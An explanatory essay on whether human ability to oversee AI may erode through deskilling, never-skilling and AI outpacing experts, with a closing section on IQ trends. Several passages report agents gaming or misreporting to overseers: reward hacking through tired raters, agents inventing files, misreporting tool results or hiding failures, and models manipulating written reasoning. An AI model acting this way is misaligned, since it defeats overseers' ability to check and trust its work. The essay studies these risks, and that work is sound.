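# Will human capacity to oversee advanced AI erode across generations?

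## What overseeing an AI system requires, and how the supply of overseers could shrink

Human oversight of AI means people watching and judging what an AI system does and, where needed, correcting or stopping it. AI companies build their safety plans on it, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require it for high-risk uses. Both depend on a supply of people able to do the job. Such rules assume that reviewers "retain the capacity to scrutinize what they approve", as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, puts it.

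*Stack Underflow* (Malouf, 2026) describes its author's loss of some of that capacity. After more than ten years of coding, Malouf now hands a good part of a software engineering job to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Malouf recently took a simple coding test, partly for fun and partly to test the old ability. Malouf could have taught someone the solution but could not write the program, and gave up. The job still consists of building and maintaining complex code, so an engineer who can no longer write a basic data structure unaided is responsible for an agent's work on much larger programs.

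This is one person's account, and it is unclear how much the loss matters. Malouf still understood how programs fit together, and a reviewer may need that more than the ability to type out a tree in Java. The larger question is whether such cases will add up over the coming decades, leaving fewer and fewer people who can tell when an AI system has made a serious mistake. The people in a field who could notice such a mistake are its pool of competent evaluators. An evaluator here is anyone whose judgement of an AI system others rely on, whether in daily use, training or an audit.

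### Four oversight roles

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. To intervene, they need both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. The paper gives the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist on duty can correct a single result, a senior radiologist audits decisions afterwards, and a clinical safety officer checks whether the tool's performance drifts over the months. Each needs different knowledge to oversee the tool. Across AI as a whole, four roles matter for the supply of overseers.

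An operator is someone who works with the system, such as a doctor, pilot or programmer. Operators need the skill of their own trade, and sometimes more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that a person who approves an AI agent's actions has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and everything it has already done. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surveyed its own staff (Anthropic, 2025), a security engineer gave an example. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior might have, and it took experience to see the danger.

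Some operators get by with less. One programmer in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) no longer aimed to read every line of AI-written code, and asked instead that people be able to diagnose the system on demand, using logs and visual tools. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, followed a more extreme case, an operator with no formal software training who ran a healthcare platform that AI agents had written. She could check whether a page worked by opening it in a private test version, but she could not see whether a backup was usable. Several automatic monitors indicated that backups were fine without establishing that a usable one existed. Her own judgement worked well where she could see the results, and the worst failures of checking came in the hidden parts of the system, where she depended on other software for information.

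Raters score or compare a model's answers during training, and developers then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters approve. A rater has to tell a correct answer from one that merely reads well. Any careful reader can do this for the tone of a chat reply, but judging a mathematical proof or a claim about a drug interaction takes a specialist. A rater's mistakes also have wider effects than an operator's, because they shape the model's later behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve fluent plans quickly, developers count the approvals as success, and training then favours plans that are easy to approve. They present this as a risk and have not measured it. They also note that developers are turning to feedback from AI systems instead of human ratings, which reduces both the demand for raters and the amount of human correction.

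Specialist auditors test models or examine how companies build them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors question AI developers about their work, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate, with no AI help allowed. The developers would have to show that they thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how they arrived at it, and that they know the findings well. They would not have to explain the internal mechanisms that make a model behave as it does, since nobody in the industry can yet do that reliably. To grade the answers, an auditor needs to know the field about as well as the developers do. Few people know it that well, and their working habits are changing. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look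 at raw code anymore".

Officials and the public decide how AI is governed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says democratic control of advanced AI depends on "an informed public debate" about capabilities, risks and safeguards. To take part in that debate, voters and legislators need to follow an argument, weigh evidence and work out which experts deserve trust, but they do not need to read code. This part of oversight therefore depends on the abilities of the general population. It also depends on trustworthy experts, because if auditors cannot tell whether a model is safe, even an attentive public has little basis for judging it.

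The roles therefore draw on different groups. Operators come from the professions, auditors from a few specialties within one or two professions, and raters from both the professions and the wider public. A change in a country's average ability directly affects its voters, but it affects auditors only if it extends to the highest-scoring few per cent, from whom most experts come.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

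The worry that automation undermines the people who supervise it is more than forty years old. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, and most later work on the subject traces back to that paper.

The argument begins with an engineer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the engineer could not work out how to automate. In practice, they have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

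Operators who take over from an automated system need skills that the automation has stopped them practising. An experienced plant operator moves the output to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Operators also step in when something has already gone wrong, which is when control takes more skill than usual.

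Knowledge decays in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge pointed out that former manual operators ran the automated plants of the time with skills they had acquired before automation, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

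Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but operators can copy down the figures without taking them in.

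Even an alert operator in full practice could not check an automatic controller's decisions as it makes them. Engineers install the controller because it does the job better than a person, deciding faster and weighing more variables. The operator can only judge in a general way whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor for the original job, it may also be too poor for this one. Bainbridge calls this monitoring role "an impossible task". She also concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because the daily work no longer provides any practice.

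Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and on observation, and did not measure a loss of skill over time. In the remark about later generations, she reports "some concern" and gives no data. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Mitchell and colleagues extend them to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

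How well the argument applies depends on the role. Bainbridge was thinking mainly of people who have seconds or minutes to act, and observed that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects is close to the original case. An auditor with three weeks and a team of colleagues is much further from it, but still fully faces the problem of judging a machine that does the job better than the auditor can.

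### Four ways oversight can weaken

Bainbridge's account combines several processes that can also occur separately, and one more lies outside it altogether.

The supply of overseers could shrink if ability falls across the population. If people reason or read less well than their parents did, for reasons such as schooling or health, every oversight role will draw on a weaker pool of candidates, even before any of them have used an AI system. The relevant evidence comes from intelligence tests and surveys of school and adult skills.

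Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, because a machine has taken over the task and the person no longer practices it. Malouf's coding test is an example. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and found others with the same worry. It called the problem the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may erode. The staff disagreed about how serious this is. One engineer was sure of losing skills but equally sure they would come back if needed. Another doubted that coding would ever return to its old form, in which case being rusty would hardly matter. All of them were describing themselves to their employer under their own names, so their answers show that some were worried but cannot establish how much skill anyone had lost.

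Never-skilling occurs when a newcomer fails to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a second-year medical resident who handed in a "flawless" AI-written patient note and struggled to explain the reasoning in it. The paper also describes mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a faulty skill that passes for a real one. In programming, the skill most at stake is debugging, which Anthropic, in a separate study of AI assistance and coding skills, regards as crucial for catching faults in AI-written code. Senior engineers learned to debug by spending long hours on broken programs, and a junior engineer misses that practice when an AI agent fixes the program in a minute.

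Finally, AI can improve faster than its overseers. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the length of task models can reliably complete had doubled in about four months, compared with an earlier trend of doubling every seven months. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI work will exceed what reviewers can handle long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. *Flow-by-Flow* similarly argues that review becomes a formality once the volume stays above reviewers' capacity, provided that output is easy to increase, review capacity grows slowly, and reviewers take the blame for errors.

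The tools that help overseers can weaken too. AI companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that this method was becoming steadily less dependable (Fortune, 2026). Some models can now manipulate their written reasoning, or finish complex tasks without writing any.

Evidence for one of these processes is poor evidence for another. A fall in average test scores does not show whether a radiologist who qualified in 2005 has become worse at reading scans after five years with an AI tool. A study showing that she has would not show whether her trainees will acquire the skill in the first place. They might fail to learn it even if they were the most capable group the hospital had ever hired. And AI can outgrow its overseers even while every measure of human ability holds steady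 or rises, if AI improves faster than people do.

Deskilling can show within a single career, but never-skilling can stay hidden for decades, until the older experts who catch the errors retire. Whether the loss then grows from one cohort to the next depends on how many experts remain to teach. Practice may restore a skill that has weakened, but someone who never learned it has to start from the beginning.

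### Lost skill, automation bias and cognitive offloading

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or its failure to flag a problem, without checking. It looks like lost skill, and the two often appear in the same studies, but it can affect people whose skills are intact. A radiologist who misses a tumour because the software did not flag it may be able to find that tumour without the software.

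Researchers can distinguish bias from lost skill by testing people with the AI switched off. If a radiologist then reads scans as well as she did before the software arrived, the problem was bias, but if she reads them worse, she has lost skill. An experiment that only counts how often people accept wrong AI suggestions cannot separate these explanations, since a person may accept a wrong answer through inattention or because they no longer know better.

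The remedies also differ. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Accountability can make a capable reviewer check more carefully, but it cannot supply a skill the reviewer lacks. Reviewers also may not notice that they lack the skill. Tsim and colleagues cite research in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors but stayed just as confident.

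Cognitive offloading is handing mental work to a tool, as a driver does with a navigation app. One engineer in Anthropic's survey said their use of Claude had grown like their use of Google Maps, which they first used only for unfamiliar routes and later for the daily commute. Offloading is a choice about effort and doesn't by itself reduce skill. It becomes deskilling if the driver can no longer get home without the app. Even then, the loss may be harmless. Another engineer was glad to have once learned to build linked lists, a basic data structure that modern programming languages handle automatically, but saw no particular need to keep building them.

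Offloading endangers oversight when people hand over the work that would have helped them understand the situation they are supposed to judge. Mitchell and colleagues believe this is already happening, and their evidence includes a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with an AI system. But people who offload writing would be expected to show less brain activity during the task. A recording made while the AI is doing the work would look much the same whether the writer had lost the ability to compose an essay or just wasn't using it.

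## Three views of where human oversight is heading

People who write about human oversight disagree about where it is heading. The erosion view is that people are already losing the abilities that oversight needs, and that each loss makes further losses more likely. The repair view is that the losses are real but narrow, and that people can limit or reverse them. The overtaking view is that human decline hardly matters, because within years AI will surpass even experts who have kept all their skills. These views can overlap. For example, an engineer can believe both that programmers are losing their skills and that AI would have surpassed them anyway.

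### Erosion that feeds itself

The erosion argument runs as follows:

1. People stay competent to check a kind of work by doing that work themselves.
2. As an AI system improves, people hand it more of the work and do less of it.
3. The people who check the system therefore get worse at checking as it improves.
4. Weak checking changes how developers train AI, how employers set workloads and whom firms hire, in ways that weaken later checking further.

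If all four statements are true, oversight will keep getting worse, and faster, unless somebody deliberately intervenes.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an article from July 2026, makes the case for the first three. The paradox is that better AI can weaken oversight: "Capability and oversight risk rise together." For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may gradually get worse at spotting strategic omissions. Automation bias also weakens oversight. A radiologist whose software has been right about a hundred scans will tend to confirm its next answer without examining the image closely.

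The article doubts that law can solve this alone. European data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and regulators insist that a human reviewer have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the data. Even if such a rule guarantees that somebody is able to intervene, that person may no longer know when to do so. Gaube and colleagues more cautiously say that the same dilemma may arise, and they treat it as a reason to invest in training overseers.

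In the World Economic Forum article, an overseer is competent if they could still do the job without the AI. This is a demanding test, because people often judge work they could not produce. Malouf, for example, could still explain a program without being able to write it. The erosion argument requires only that people get worse at checking work when they stop doing it. The article doesn't estimate how much worse they get, which matters a great deal.

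The fourth statement makes the argument more alarming than Bainbridge's original one about industrial plants, because it describes a decline that reinforces itself. Mitchell and colleagues fear that this happens through training. Developers judge AI agents partly by how many tasks they complete and how often people reject what they do. Suppose an agent proposes a plan for reorganising a customer database. An alert overseer reads the plan, notices that one step deletes records before anyone has copied them, and withholds approval. A tired overseer, or one who no longer knows databases well, reads a confident summary and approves. Training on many such approvals favours confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less likely to notice a fault.

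This result can arise without any developer wanting it, whenever actions win approval without being correct and properly examined. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that the human rater "can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". Researchers have already seen agents hide failures by inventing files or presenting results they could not support. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its overseer will skip could hide its failures there.

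The evidence covers only part of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' analysis of real conversations with Claude, in which users favourably rated exchanges that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. This supports the claim that approval is a poor guide to quality, but it does not show that raters are becoming less able, or that training on their ratings has made the next group of raters worse.

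A similar loop could run through the workplace even if the model never changed. In *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), it starts when AI output becomes more polished and staff check it less. Managers see work moving smoothly and raise quotas, which leaves less time for each check, and people's ability to check in depth declines further. This version would be easier to confirm or refute, since many employers could look up whether quotas had risen and review times had fallen. An employer could also break the loop by not raising quotas.

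In a 2026 paper, Lain McNeill tries to turn the whole process into a formal theory. McNeill argues that plans for aligning AI treat the mental capacity of human evaluators as constant, when it can fall. McNeill represents this capacity as M(t), or meaning-making capacity over time, which combines sustained analytical reasoning, intentional agency, narrative coherence, emotional regulation and temporal integration (roughly, the ability to connect past, present and future).

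McNeill bases the expected behaviour of M(t) on research on tipping points. Near a threshold, a little extra pressure can cause a sudden, large fall, which may persist after the pressure eases (hysteresis). For instance, a clear lake that fertiliser has turned murky can stay murky after the fertiliser drops back to its old level. People would also struggle to notice the decline, because their ability to detect it would decline too. If McNeill is right, waiting for clear signs of trouble before acting would be a serious mistake.

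M(t) is still a largely untested hypothesis. McNeill draws on other people's findings, including a meta-analysis covering 98,299 people, a population survey, a brain-imaging study and testimony to legislators about falling intelligence scores. Such findings may show that particular abilities are weaker in particular groups, but to show a tipping point, researchers would have to measure the same capacity repeatedly over years and find a sudden drop. The paper offers five predictions that could prove the theory wrong and outlines a programme of four papers to test it. McNeill also counts the work of Sharma and colleagues as independent confirmation, but Mitchell and colleagues rely on the same analysis, so the two papers are less independent as evidence than they look.

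Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), an essay by a university professor, extends the erosion argument from individual careers to whole generations. It argues that the people who get the most out of AI today learned their trades before it existed, and know what to ask and where a confident answer is likely to be wrong. The essay calls this expert class "a stock, not a flow", and says the economy is using it up without replacing it.

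On this view, employers judge junior staff by the work they hand in, not by the skills they are building. A junior analyst who writes a memo with AI hands in much the same memo as one who writes it unaided, and looks more productive. But the unaided work teaches an analyst to spot a flawed argument in a partner's draft ten years later. AI also does much of the routine work that firms used to give to juniors, and studies of payrolls and job postings suggest that firms using AI now hire fewer of them. This makes sense for a single firm, which can hope to recruit senior people elsewhere later on, but if every firm does it, there will be nobody to recruit.

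The author expects that by the 2040s, senior staff will be productive on familiar tasks and much weaker on new or ambiguous ones. The essay is about productivity and innovation, but its argument also applies to oversight because the same people do the checking. An evaluator who is good only at familiar cases would be a poor safeguard against an AI system that fails in unfamiliar ways. In the essay's example of a new programming language with no existing code for AI to learn from, the people best able to judge the language's quality would be those who learned to program without relying on AI. However, the essay bases its twenty-year forecast on hiring data from only the short time since generative AI came into wide use, and on one professor's observations of how students use these tools.

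### Losses that people can limit or repair

Those who expect the losses to stay small accept that people lose skills to machines, but ask which skills, and whether anyone still needs them. *No, AI won't deskill students*, a blog essay, gives the example of long division, which people lost the ability to do by hand once they no longer needed to. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, gives older examples. Sailors who adopted the sextant lost an older skill of steering by the stars, and satellite navigation later replaced sextant skills too. Model T owners had to be part-time mechanics, whereas today's engines are reliable enough that drivers can ignore how they work. In each case, individuals became less skilled but overall performance improved.

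On this view, the useful comparison is between people who work with AI and people who work without it. Appiah accepts that doctors in one study found fewer polyps unaided after a period of working with AI, but he thinks the trade is worthwhile if doctors and AI together miss fewer cancers. He also argues that people's skill can move from producing work to judging it. Programmers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, spent less time writing code and more time checking it for errors. If that pattern is general, working with AI gives people practice at the checking that oversight requires.

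Appiah's most distinctive argument is that knowledge belongs to networks of people more than to individuals. The philosopher Hilary Putnam remarked that he could use the word "elm" without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because botanists and foresters could. Appiah thinks many reserve skills work the same way and "just need to exist somewhere in the system". The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation because it feared an enemy might jam satellite signals. Most sailors will never need a sextant, but a few who can use one might be enough for a fleet. A hospital network might not need every radiologist to read scans well unaided, as long as enough of them could and the others could reach them in time.

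Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, set different limits on the damage by separating skills from basic abilities. A skill, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft, comes from practice, and they are nearly certain that people who hand the practice to AI will learn it less well. They also expect skills people already have to decay. Basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, underlie many skills and seem to resist change. Brain-training programmes make people better at the trained task but not at thinking in general. Cash and colleagues reason that if months of deliberate exercise barely raise these abilities, handing tasks to AI may not lower them much either.

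This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, because an ability that is hard to raise may still be possible to lower. Cash and colleagues point out that schooling seems to change basic abilities modestly, and they leave open whether decades of reliance on AI, or reliance that starts in early childhood, might do so too. If they are right about adults, a programmer who had lost the ability to debug would still have the basic abilities needed to relearn it. The loss could then be repaired, but only if somebody noticed it and paid for the retraining.

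How people use AI matters as well. A student with a maths problem can let the AI submit the answer, read through its solution, ask for an explanation, or ask only for a hint. Cash and colleagues expect these to have different effects, and cite a school experiment in which a tutor that withheld answers did not measurably harm students' later unaided performance. The Brookings essay agrees that AI could be an excellent tutor, so the disagreement is mainly about incentives. It argues that most students ask for the solution instead, and that a model that refused would lose them to a competitor.

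The same caution about long-range forecasts applies to intelligence test scores. Average scores rose through most of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), and the recent falls in some countries cover only a few decades. Those falls may be temporary, and they are weak grounds for predicting what people will be able to do in 2070. Besides, societies with lower average scores than today's built jet airliners and nuclear power stations. That is only partly reassuring for oversight, which gets harder as AI improves.

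Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that AI's effects on people's thinking are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They argue that users have to authorise an agent's actions, whereas they evaluate the pages a search engine returns, and that following a plan of many steps as it runs takes more mental effort than judging a web page. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. One study they cite found that training models to reason better also made them more prone to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned.

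Their comparison with search engines explains why adapting to agents should be harder, but people could still adapt. They also cite users' own reports of declining attention and recordings of brain activity during AI use, but neither can settle whether the effects will fade with experience. Their point about speed is stronger. A user might spend six months learning which mistakes an agent tends to make, then have to start again when the developer replaces it with a model that makes different mistakes.

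The comparison with calculators has drawn a similar reply. Schools coped with calculators by teaching arithmetic by hand first and allowing them once pupils could recognise a wrong answer. Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (2026), a companion to the essay on expertise, recommends the same order for AI but predicts that it will be harder to maintain. A calculator gives correct answers, whereas an AI model's answer about a contract clause or a drug interaction may sound confident but be wrong. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide whether to add or subtract, but AI makes that choice too. AI can also write a whole essay, while a calculator saves a few seconds of arithmetic.

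People could safely forget long division because nobody needs to catch a calculator's mistakes. AI systems need oversight because they make mistakes, some of them serious, so people will still need to recognise a bad answer even when they no longer need to work out the answer themselves.

Appiah accepts much of this. He writes that "collaboration presupposes competence", and he warns of erosive de-skilling, in which people lose basic capacities and gain nothing in return. He suggests that workplaces hold regular drills in which staff have to challenge the machine. The repair view is therefore partly a prediction about institutions. Its holders can show that many losses are repairable, but this does not show that hospitals and software companies will spend money on repairing them.

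### AI that outgrows its experts

On the overtaking view, oversight by unaided people would fail even if every radiologist, programmer and mathematician kept the full skill they had in 2022. Experts improve slowly if at all, while AI has improved enormously within a few years and is still improving. An evaluator can reliably judge only work that is not too far beyond their own level, so unaided experts will lose the ability to judge AI's most advanced work.

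Experts with PhDs correctly answer about 65% of GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The strongest version of GPT-4 tested when the benchmark came out in late 2023 scored 39%, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum article. The best system of 2023 solved under 5% of the problems in SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. Leading systems now solve well over 90% of a version that people have checked for quality. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) also starts from the fact that AI is surpassing people in competition mathematics and coding.

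If the expert and the model make unrelated mistakes, their GPQA scores imply that the model is right and the expert wrong on about 33% of questions (0.94 × 0.35), while the expert is right and the model wrong on about 4% (0.06 × 0.65). When only one of them is right, the model is right roughly nine times out of ten. An expert who overruled the model at every disagreement would therefore introduce many more errors than they corrected. To catch the model's errors in that 4% without doing so, the expert would need some way to tell those cases from the rest.

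Exam questions are an imperfect guide to oversight because they have known answers, and because an auditor with weeks to examine a system has advantages that a person taking a test lacks. Checking work can also be easier than producing it. A locksmith may need an hour to open a safe, but anyone can see whether the door is open. The overtaking argument is therefore strongest for work whose errors are hard to see even after it is finished, such as a long chain of scientific reasoning or a large program with a hidden flaw.

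Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, add that expert-level AI fails in ways people don't expect. A senior doctor knows the typical mistakes of junior doctors, partly from having made them. That knowledge is less useful with a system that solves a hard problem and then makes a mistake no person would. They also note that employers who delegate to people can rely on social norms and institutions that do not constrain AI. They still expect the cognitive and social sciences to play a major part in making AI safe.

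If people cannot keep up unaided, they will need help or oversight will fail. Assisted oversight, also called scalable oversight, uses other AI systems or formal checks to help people judge work beyond their unaided skill. For instance, a proof checker is a program that confirms each step of a mathematical proof, so a mathematician doesn't have to follow every step. People still have to decide what to check and whether the check tests the right thing, which is where the healthcare platform's backup monitors fell short.

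Mitchell and colleagues doubt that tools alone can solve the problem. They think AI use weakens people's ability to follow explanations and detailed logs, which help only those who can follow them. An explanation may also be wrong, and it may fix an idea in readers' minds before they have thought about the case. This objection is fair for tools that give people more to read, but it applies less to a proof checker, which does the checking itself and leaves a person to confirm that the theorem is the right one.

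Some people go further and expect oversight to become unnecessary once developers have trained AI systems to want what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require. Such training has also relied largely on human ratings, so it faces the same problem of raters who approve whatever reads well. The hope that alignment will replace oversight therefore depends on whether raters, human or AI, can recognise good behaviour.

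If assisted oversight still relies on people at some stage, a decline in their ability at that stage matters, so the claim that human decline is beside the point is too strong. Timing also matters, because erosion across generations would take decades. A shortage of experts in 2045 would make little difference if AI had already surpassed all of them in 2030. But forecasts of when AI will surpass experts vary widely, and it may happen much later in some fields than in others.

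### Five questions in dispute

The disagreements come down to five questions.

1. Are recent generations less able than earlier ones? McNeill cites falling intelligence scores as part of the case for a decline, and sceptics answer that a few decades of scores are too little to extrapolate from. It is also unclear whether any fall reaches the top scorers.

2. Do experts lose the skills they hand over to machines? Cash and colleagues expect this as firmly as Mitchell and colleagues do, so the dispute is mostly about size and speed. It also matters whether experts lose the ability to judge work or only the ability to do it, and how quickly practice brings either one back. Aviation and medicine have both relied on automation for long enough to provide evidence.

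3. Do newcomers still become experts? The Brookings essays predict that many will not, because AI does the work that used to train them and firms hire fewer of them. Appiah and Cash and colleagues think well-designed AI could teach newcomers effectively. Whether a tutor works in a trial and whether students choose to use it that way are different matters, and both affect the answer.

4. Do losses pass from one generation to the next, or do enough experts remain to teach? Appiah's answer is to keep a small reserve of skilled people, which raises the problem of how many a field needs and who will pay them to stay in practice.

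5. Does oversight need unaided human skill at all? The World Economic Forum article treats the ability to do the job without AI as the mark of a real overseer, while supporters of assisted oversight hope to manage without it. If people with good tools can catch serious errors in work they could not do themselves, losses of unaided skill become much less dangerous. If the tools themselves depend on experts to build, test and interpret them, a shrinking supply of experts would eventually weaken assisted oversight too.

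## Whether intelligence test scores are falling, and what a fall means

Claims that recent generations are less able than earlier ones rest largely on recent falls in intelligence test scores in several rich countries. It is harder to show that people have become worse at thinking than to show that scores have fallen, because a score depends on the test as well as on the person taking it.

### How the tests are scored

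To set IQ scores, a test publisher gives the questions to a sample that matches the population, sets the average at 100, and scales the scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115 (a standard deviation, or measure of spread, of 15 points). An IQ therefore shows where someone stands among people of the same age at the time the publisher collected the sample, so a score of 100 is not a fixed amount of ability.

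Publishers now collect new samples every 10 to 15 years and set the average IQ on each new version of a test to 100, so average IQs cannot reveal a change between generations. Researchers need either an old test that later generations also took, or a group of people who took both the old version and the new one. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, explain how this works for the Wechsler scales, the most popular IQ tests. If people get a higher IQ on the old version than on the new one, the population has become better at the questions since the publisher set the old average. American courts take the gap seriously because the Constitution bars executing people with an intellectual disability, and a test with ten-year-old norms can overstate a defendant's IQ by about three points.

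That correction of three points a decade comes from the Flynn effect, the long rise in scores that James Flynn documented in the 1980s. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that scores worldwide rose by about 30 points between 1909 and 2013. The gains were larger in fluid reasoning, such as finding the missing shape in a pattern, than in acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary.

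A 30-point rise since 1909 means that the average person of 1909 would score about 70 today, around the level at which clinicians diagnose intellectual disability. Far fewer than half of the people in 1909 were intellectually disabled, so part of the rise must reflect something other than general ability. The same may be true of the fall.

### The Danish peak

Conscription provides some of the best evidence, because armies have given the same test to most young men for decades. Teasdale and Owen (2005), in *A long-term rise and recent decline in intelligence test performance*, analysed the scores of 549,149 Danish men tested between 1959 and 2004. The test had 78 questions on patterns, verbal analogies, number sequences and geometric figures, and had not changed since 1957.

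Danish men's test scores rose by a little over three IQ points in each of the first two decades after 1959, by nearly two in the third, and by 1.3 between 1989 and the peak in 1998. Scores had lost that last 1.3 points by 2000 and had not regained them by 2004. The men of 2004 still scored about eight points above those of 1959. Much of the long rise came from a drop in the number of very low scores, as the share of men in the lowest two of nine score bands fell from 15.6% to 2.8%.

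*The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a later study of Danish men, cites a review that found reversals of the earlier rise in scores in seven European countries, among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

### Comparing brothers in Norway

Average scores can fall because people from the same kinds of families score lower than before, or because the mix of families has changed. According to an old hypothesis called dysgenic fertility, less able parents have more children, so each generation inherits slightly less potential. Immigration could also change the mix.

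Comparing brothers can test these explanations. Full brothers have the same parents, so a younger brother gets neither better nor worse genes on average than an older one. If a changing mix of families caused the whole fall, brothers born ten years apart should score about the same, apart from the small disadvantage that later-born children usually have. If a change in the surroundings of all families caused it, the younger brother should score lower by about as much as the national average fell in those ten years.

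Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, made this comparison for Norwegian men born from 1962 to 1991, using conscription scores and official family records. They measured the trend across families by averaging the scores of first-born sons in each birth year, as they explain in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019). The average rose from the 1962 cohort to the 1975 cohort and then fell just as clearly.

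The first comparison within families used all the available scores and adjusted only for birth order and each family's average. It showed the same rise and turning point as the comparison across families, but a much smaller fall. On its own, this result would have left open the possibility that a changing mix of families explained part of the fall across families.

The second comparison used families whose first two children were both boys, and was corrected for three sources of bias. First, brothers of top scorers tend to score closer to the average, because a top score partly reflects luck that a brother does not share. Second, the disadvantage of being born second can change over time, for instance if more younger sons finish secondary school. Third, more men were missing scores towards the end of the period, and men with missing scores tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the recorded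 averages understated the fall. With these corrections, the trend between brothers matched the trend across families, both when scores rose and when they fell.

The match depends on the corrections, but other evidence also counts against a genetic explanation. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found that more able men tended to have more children than less able men. Genetic change and changes in the mix of families are therefore poor explanations for the Norwegian fall.

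The comparison does not identify the cause. Anything that changed between the brothers' childhoods could be responsible, including lessons, reading habits and computer games. The test may also have become dated. If a vocabulary question uses a word that went out of fashion in 1985, the younger brother is less likely to know it, however able he is.

Chatbots cannot have caused this fall, and smartphones and social media arrived too late to have started it. Norwegian men take the test at about 18, so the first cohorts in the decline took it around 1994 and the last cohort in the study took it around 2009, well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

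### American adults and the countries still gaining

Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023), in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, studied 394,378 adults who took a free online personality survey between 2006 and 2018. The survey included reasoning questions, and the researchers compared the scores of people who were the same age in different years. After adjustment for education and gender, scores on figure patterns fell by about two IQ points a decade and scores on letter and number series by almost three. Verbal reasoning scores changed little. Scores for mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes, which the survey measured only from 2011, rose by about two points a decade. Where scores fell, they fell most steeply among people aged 18 to 22.

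The overall score fell by about two points per decade without the adjustments and by about three and a half with them. It is hard to know which figure is better, because later volunteers were more educated. If the survey had begun to attract more educated people, the adjustment would be right. But if more Americans were going to university, graduates would be a less selective group than before, and scores could fall at every level of education even if no one had become less able.

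The volunteers found the survey through search engines and social media, and took it to get feedback on their personalities. About 65% were women, and the largest group were still at college. A change in who takes online quizzes, or in how hard they try, could produce a trend that did not exist in the country as a whole. In Northwestern University's *Americans IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), Dworak warned against concluding that Americans were getting less intelligent, and suggested that people might just be getting worse at this kind of test.

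A different method shows a rise in American scores. Winter and colleagues used the results of 186 people aged 16 to 90 who had taken both the 2008 and 2024 versions of the adult Wechsler test. Their scores imply a gain of 1.2 points a decade, well below the traditional three, and a separate group of 98 sixteen-year-olds gave the same figure. These groups are small, and taking two similar tests within weeks gives people practice. The American evidence supports a slowdown better than a reversal.

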